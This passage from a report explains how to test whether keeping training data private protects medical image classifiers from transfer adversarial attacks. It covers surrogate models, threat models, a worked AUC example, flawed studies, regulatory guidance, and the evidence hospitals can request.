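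The tester should also attack with several surrogates combined, which Carlini and colleagues say works better than using one. It is difficult to choose a single strong surrogate in advance. Fenaux and colleagues took ten defended models, from the least to the most resistant to white-box attack, and used each to attack the other defended models. A surrogate's resistance didn't reliably predict how well its attacks transferred. The correlations were between −0.5 and 0.5 for the nine attacks, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

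Two more tests help interpret the grid. A white-box attack shows the worst case and confirms that the attack software works. A noise control shuffles the positions of the attack's pixel changes to separate the effect of a calculated attack from ordinary damage to the image. At three times the usual budget, shuffled changes from the single-step attack (FGSM) lowered the AUC of Bortsova and colleagues' retinal classifiers from 0.86 to 0.73. Without the control, a tester would have attributed that entire drop to transfer.

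The tester must not tune the attack on the target system, because an outsider who can't query that system couldn't do so. Tuning on stand-in models is fair. The tester should report both the average result and the most damaging one, since the most damaging attack usually can't be identified until after the test.

### The strongest attacker and the likely attacker

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defence works and designs an attack to defeat it. Standard attacks with default settings are not enough. Against a system trained on private data, an adaptive attacker would gather similar public images, combine surrogate models of several designs, try the popular pre-trained networks and use attack methods designed to transfer between models.

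Under one testing standard, a defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract information about it by querying the system. Private training data meets neither condition, so by this standard a tester should give the attacker the data.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets a lower minimum. A convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the network design and training algorithm and submit queries. A developer could meet this minimum while keeping the training data secret, but would have to test query attacks, which Bortsova and colleagues excluded.

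Bortsova and colleagues reply that Carlini and colleagues' advice is meant to find the limit of a system's resistance, whereas real attackers are unlikely to know everything about their target. They want testers to also estimate what a likely attacker could do. They suggest varying anything the surrogate and target might share, including the loss function, image preparation, data augmentation and regularisation. They also describe private evaluations, in which a company or an outside organisation tests a closed system against the most likely attacks without publishing the details.

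Carlini and colleagues' approach measures how badly a system could fail, while Bortsova and colleagues' approach measures how much harm a plausible outsider would do. Only the second kind of test can support a claim about private data, because the first uses a white-box attack, which works equally well whether the data are public or private. The white-box result still matters to a hospital because it shows what could happen if the model leaked.

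A weakness of realistic testing is that the developer decides what counts as realistic. A developer could assume that attackers cannot query the model, use the same starting weights or combine surrogates, and then report an excellent result. The developer should therefore write down the threat model before testing begins, with a reason for every restriction. For example, if clinics see the system's output every day, the developer needs a strong justification for assuming that an attacker cannot query the model.

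### A worked example with retinal images

The main retinal experiment gives enough figures for a simple calculation. When target and surrogate shared a network design and both started from random weights, the average results were:

| Situation | Target's AUC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 |
| Surrogate trained on other patients | 0.56 |
| Surrogate trained on the target's own data | 0.44 |

An attacker with the data lowers the AUC by 0.42. Keeping the data private recovers 0.12 of that, or 29%.

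Suppose there is a 20% chance that the data leaks to the attacker. The expected AUC under attack is then

0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.536

A 20% chance of a leak reduces the expected benefit of privacy from 0.12 to 0.096. The 20% is invented, and a developer would struggle to justify any figure. The FDA says in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) that historical data and modelling can't give the likelihood of a security incident, and it tells manufacturers to assess instead how easily someone could exploit a weakness.

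It is more useful to try every possible value of p, the chance of a leak. The expected AUC is 0.56 − 0.12p, so it must be between 0.44 and 0.56. If a hospital required an AUC of at least 0.80 under attack, this system would fail even if the data were certain never to leak, so there would be no point in arguing over p.

Someone who steals the developer's data might also take the model's weights. In the 2018 demonstration by Finlayson and colleagues, a white-box attack reduced a retinal classifier's AUC to 0.000. If that also happened here, a 20% chance of losing both data and weights would lower the expected AUC to about 0.45. This developer would benefit more from protecting the weights than from protecting the images.

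### How a shared pre-trained start changes the verdict

Many developers would start this classifier from public ImageNet weights. For that version, Bortsova and colleagues tested only the top row of the grid, where the surrogate has the target's own data. When the surrogate and target had the same design, the attack lowered the target's AUC to 0.00 if the surrogate also started from ImageNet weights, and to 0.80 if it started from random weights. That 0.80 difference is nearly seven times the effect of having the target's images in the random-start example, although some of it arises because the random-start surrogate was a weaker classifier.

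The study has no result for the same target attacked with a pre-trained surrogate that learned from other patients, so G is unknown. The closest result is for the small pre-trained target, whose AUC fell to 0.13 under such an attack. If the full-sized target also fell to 0.13, keeping the data private would recover 0.13 of AUC, almost the same as in the random-start example. With a 20% chance of a leak, the expected AUC would be about 0.10.

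A developer could truthfully report a similar gain from privacy in both cases, even though under attack one system would be close to guessing and the other would rank most healthy eyes above diseased ones. A buyer therefore needs to see the attacked AUC as well as G, and results for surrogates with matching starting weights.

### Evaluations that mislead

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found no standard way to evaluate transfer attacks. They say this may have biased comparisons between methods. Three other evaluations show how a test can go wrong.

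Ghamizi and colleagues looked at 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers. All 16 drew their conclusions from a single collection of X-rays, nine tested only one network design, and only five considered an attacker without full access to the model. Their own evaluation covered three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases.

It also showed that which model resisted attack best depended on the measure. The model trained on NIH images did best when each model was scored on its top-ranked label, but the model trained on the combined collections did best when the top three labels were scored. A developer could therefore choose the measure that favoured its product.

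One of these measures, top-one accuracy, also fails a basic check. Carlini and colleagues point out that a larger budget should always make an attack more successful, because the attacker could still choose the smaller change. In the X-ray tests, top-three accuracy fell from about 35% to 13% as the budget grew, as it should, but top-one accuracy rose. Part of the problem may be that an X-ray with no findings has no correct top label, since all its true labels are tied at zero. Top-one accuracy has no clear meaning for these images, which are common in the NIH collection.

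Even a very large study can provide little evidence about medical systems. In April 2026 Curl and colleagues reported results for 3,500 combinations of images, networks, attacks and budgets (the size of change allowed), but the networks had not been fine-tuned on the medical tasks. When the researchers increased the budget sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 grey levels out of 255, transfer success between convolutional networks (the older of the two families tested) rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. They concluded that success has little to do with the size of the change.

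A likelier explanation is that the networks were already wrong about most of the images. The study counts any misclassified image as a successful attack and doesn't report accuracy before the attack. Three of its four collections have five to nine classes, so a network that guessed uniformly at random would be wrong 80–89% of the time without any attack. Reporting the accuracy before the attack would have shown whether this was the problem.

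A July 2026 paper, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured how much generous rules can inflate transfer. The test used 500 everyday photographs that every model classified correctly before the attack, and each attack was prepared on an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded against three other networks.

| Attacker's goal | Largest change, in grey levels | Best attack | PGD |
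|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 16 | 71.9 | 6.2 |
| Any wrong answer | 4 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| One chosen wrong answer | 16 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| One chosen wrong answer | 4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Many studies use the rules in the top row. Under those rules, replacing the ResNet-50 surrogate with one trained to resist attack raised PGD's success rate from 6.2% to 78.5%, so the choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of attack. According to the paper, large changes to an image may simply damage it enough to confuse any model.

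If nearly every attack succeeds or fails, changing the surrogate's training data can't make much difference. A developer could test at a budget where every attack fails and credit private data for the result. Running the grid at several budgets and plotting attacked AUC against budget for each kind of data would expose this.

The stricter rules have drawbacks too. They allow only one surrogate at a time, so they understate what a capable attacker could do. They also use only images that every model gets right, which excludes the borderline cases a dishonest dermatologist would be most likely to alter. Reporting those cases separately makes more sense than discarding them.

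### Visibility, clean accuracy and harm to patients

The budget should depend on who will see the image. Bortsova and colleagues recommend tuning it for each type of scan and stating how the tester judged whether a change was visible. They also calculated a structural similarity score, but that score has no accepted threshold for when people start to notice a change.

In a blinded test, clinicians could look at a mixture of altered and unaltered scans and identify the altered ones. If they make 200 independent judgements, half of them on altered scans, getting more than about 57% right would suggest that they can see the changes. If no person looks at the scan before the software does, the tester should also try larger changes.

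A test should report the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs alongside every result under attack, because a bad model can look very resistant. This happened with the small retinal classifier that started from random weights.

AUC also doesn't show what would happen to patients. Using the hospital's own referral threshold, the tester should report how many diseased patients the attack would cause the hospital to send home and how many healthy ones it would cause it to refer. Separate figures are useful because different attackers want opposite errors. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting the images on which at least one attack succeeded, because the average for each attack can hide how many patients are vulnerable to at least one of them.

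Some wrong answers about a chest X-ray are worse than others. Ghamizi and colleagues tried to measure this with an attack that pushes each model towards findings that rarely occur together with its original answer. The NIH-trained model's top-one accuracy was 13.8% under an ordinary white-box attack and 2.7% under this one. Rarity is a crude substitute for harm, because two findings that often occur together may still need very different treatment, so clinicians should decide which errors matter most.

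### What the security rules ask for

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance in February 2026. The guidance is not binding, but since March 2023 US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit security information when they seek authorisation. This includes a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found later and a list of the device's software components.

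The FDA recommends a threat model that covers the whole system, including its suppliers and the hospital network. It advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls that network and can alter the data passing through it. Such an attacker could change a scan on its way to the classifier, so a developer following this advice can't dismiss adversarial examples by saying that nobody could access the images.

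Manufacturers should also submit the results of security testing. For penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, the FDA wants to know how independent and skilled the testers were, what they tested, how long the tests lasted, what methods they used and what they found. If an outside company did the work, the manufacturer should submit the original report. Testing should continue after release at intervals that suit the risk, for example every year.

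The recommended tests, such as feeding in malformed data and scanning for known flaws, come from ordinary software security and don't include transfer attacks. The agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices lists altered inputs among the threats to consider, but it doesn't prescribe a comparison like the one above. A manufacturer could follow all this advice and still have no evidence about whether private data protects its system.

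The FDA wants users to receive the list of components, which may conflict with advice from Bortsova and colleagues that developers not reveal a model's starting weights. If a public pre-trained network counts as a component, every customer would learn which network an attacker would need to download. That is another reason to test with matching weights rather than rely on keeping them secret.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model produce errors. The article doesn't specify a test or a passing score. Whether it will apply directly to medical devices depends on the outcome of changes the European Commission proposed in late 2025.

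The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an updated taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes how an attacker who can't see inside a system can develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the real one. The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no tests, but its terms would help a developer and a hospital agree on what a threat model covers.

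### Evidence to request

A hospital or regulator considering a claim of this kind should ask the developer for:

- a threat model written before testing, with a reason for each limit on the attacker, especially any limit on queries
- the sources of the development data and starting weights, in confidence if necessary, and a list of who else holds them
- the clean AUC, and the attacked AUC for surrogates trained on the target's own data, on other patients from the same source, on another hospital's scans and on public images
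- the difference that private data makes, with its margin of error and the number of training runs
- the same results for matching and different designs and starting weights, and for several surrogates combined
- white-box, query-attack and noise-control results, at several budgets
- the number of patients wrongly sent home or referred at the score the clinic will use, and how the tester judged whether the changes were visible
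- the original test report, the testers' relationship to the developer, and the date of the next test
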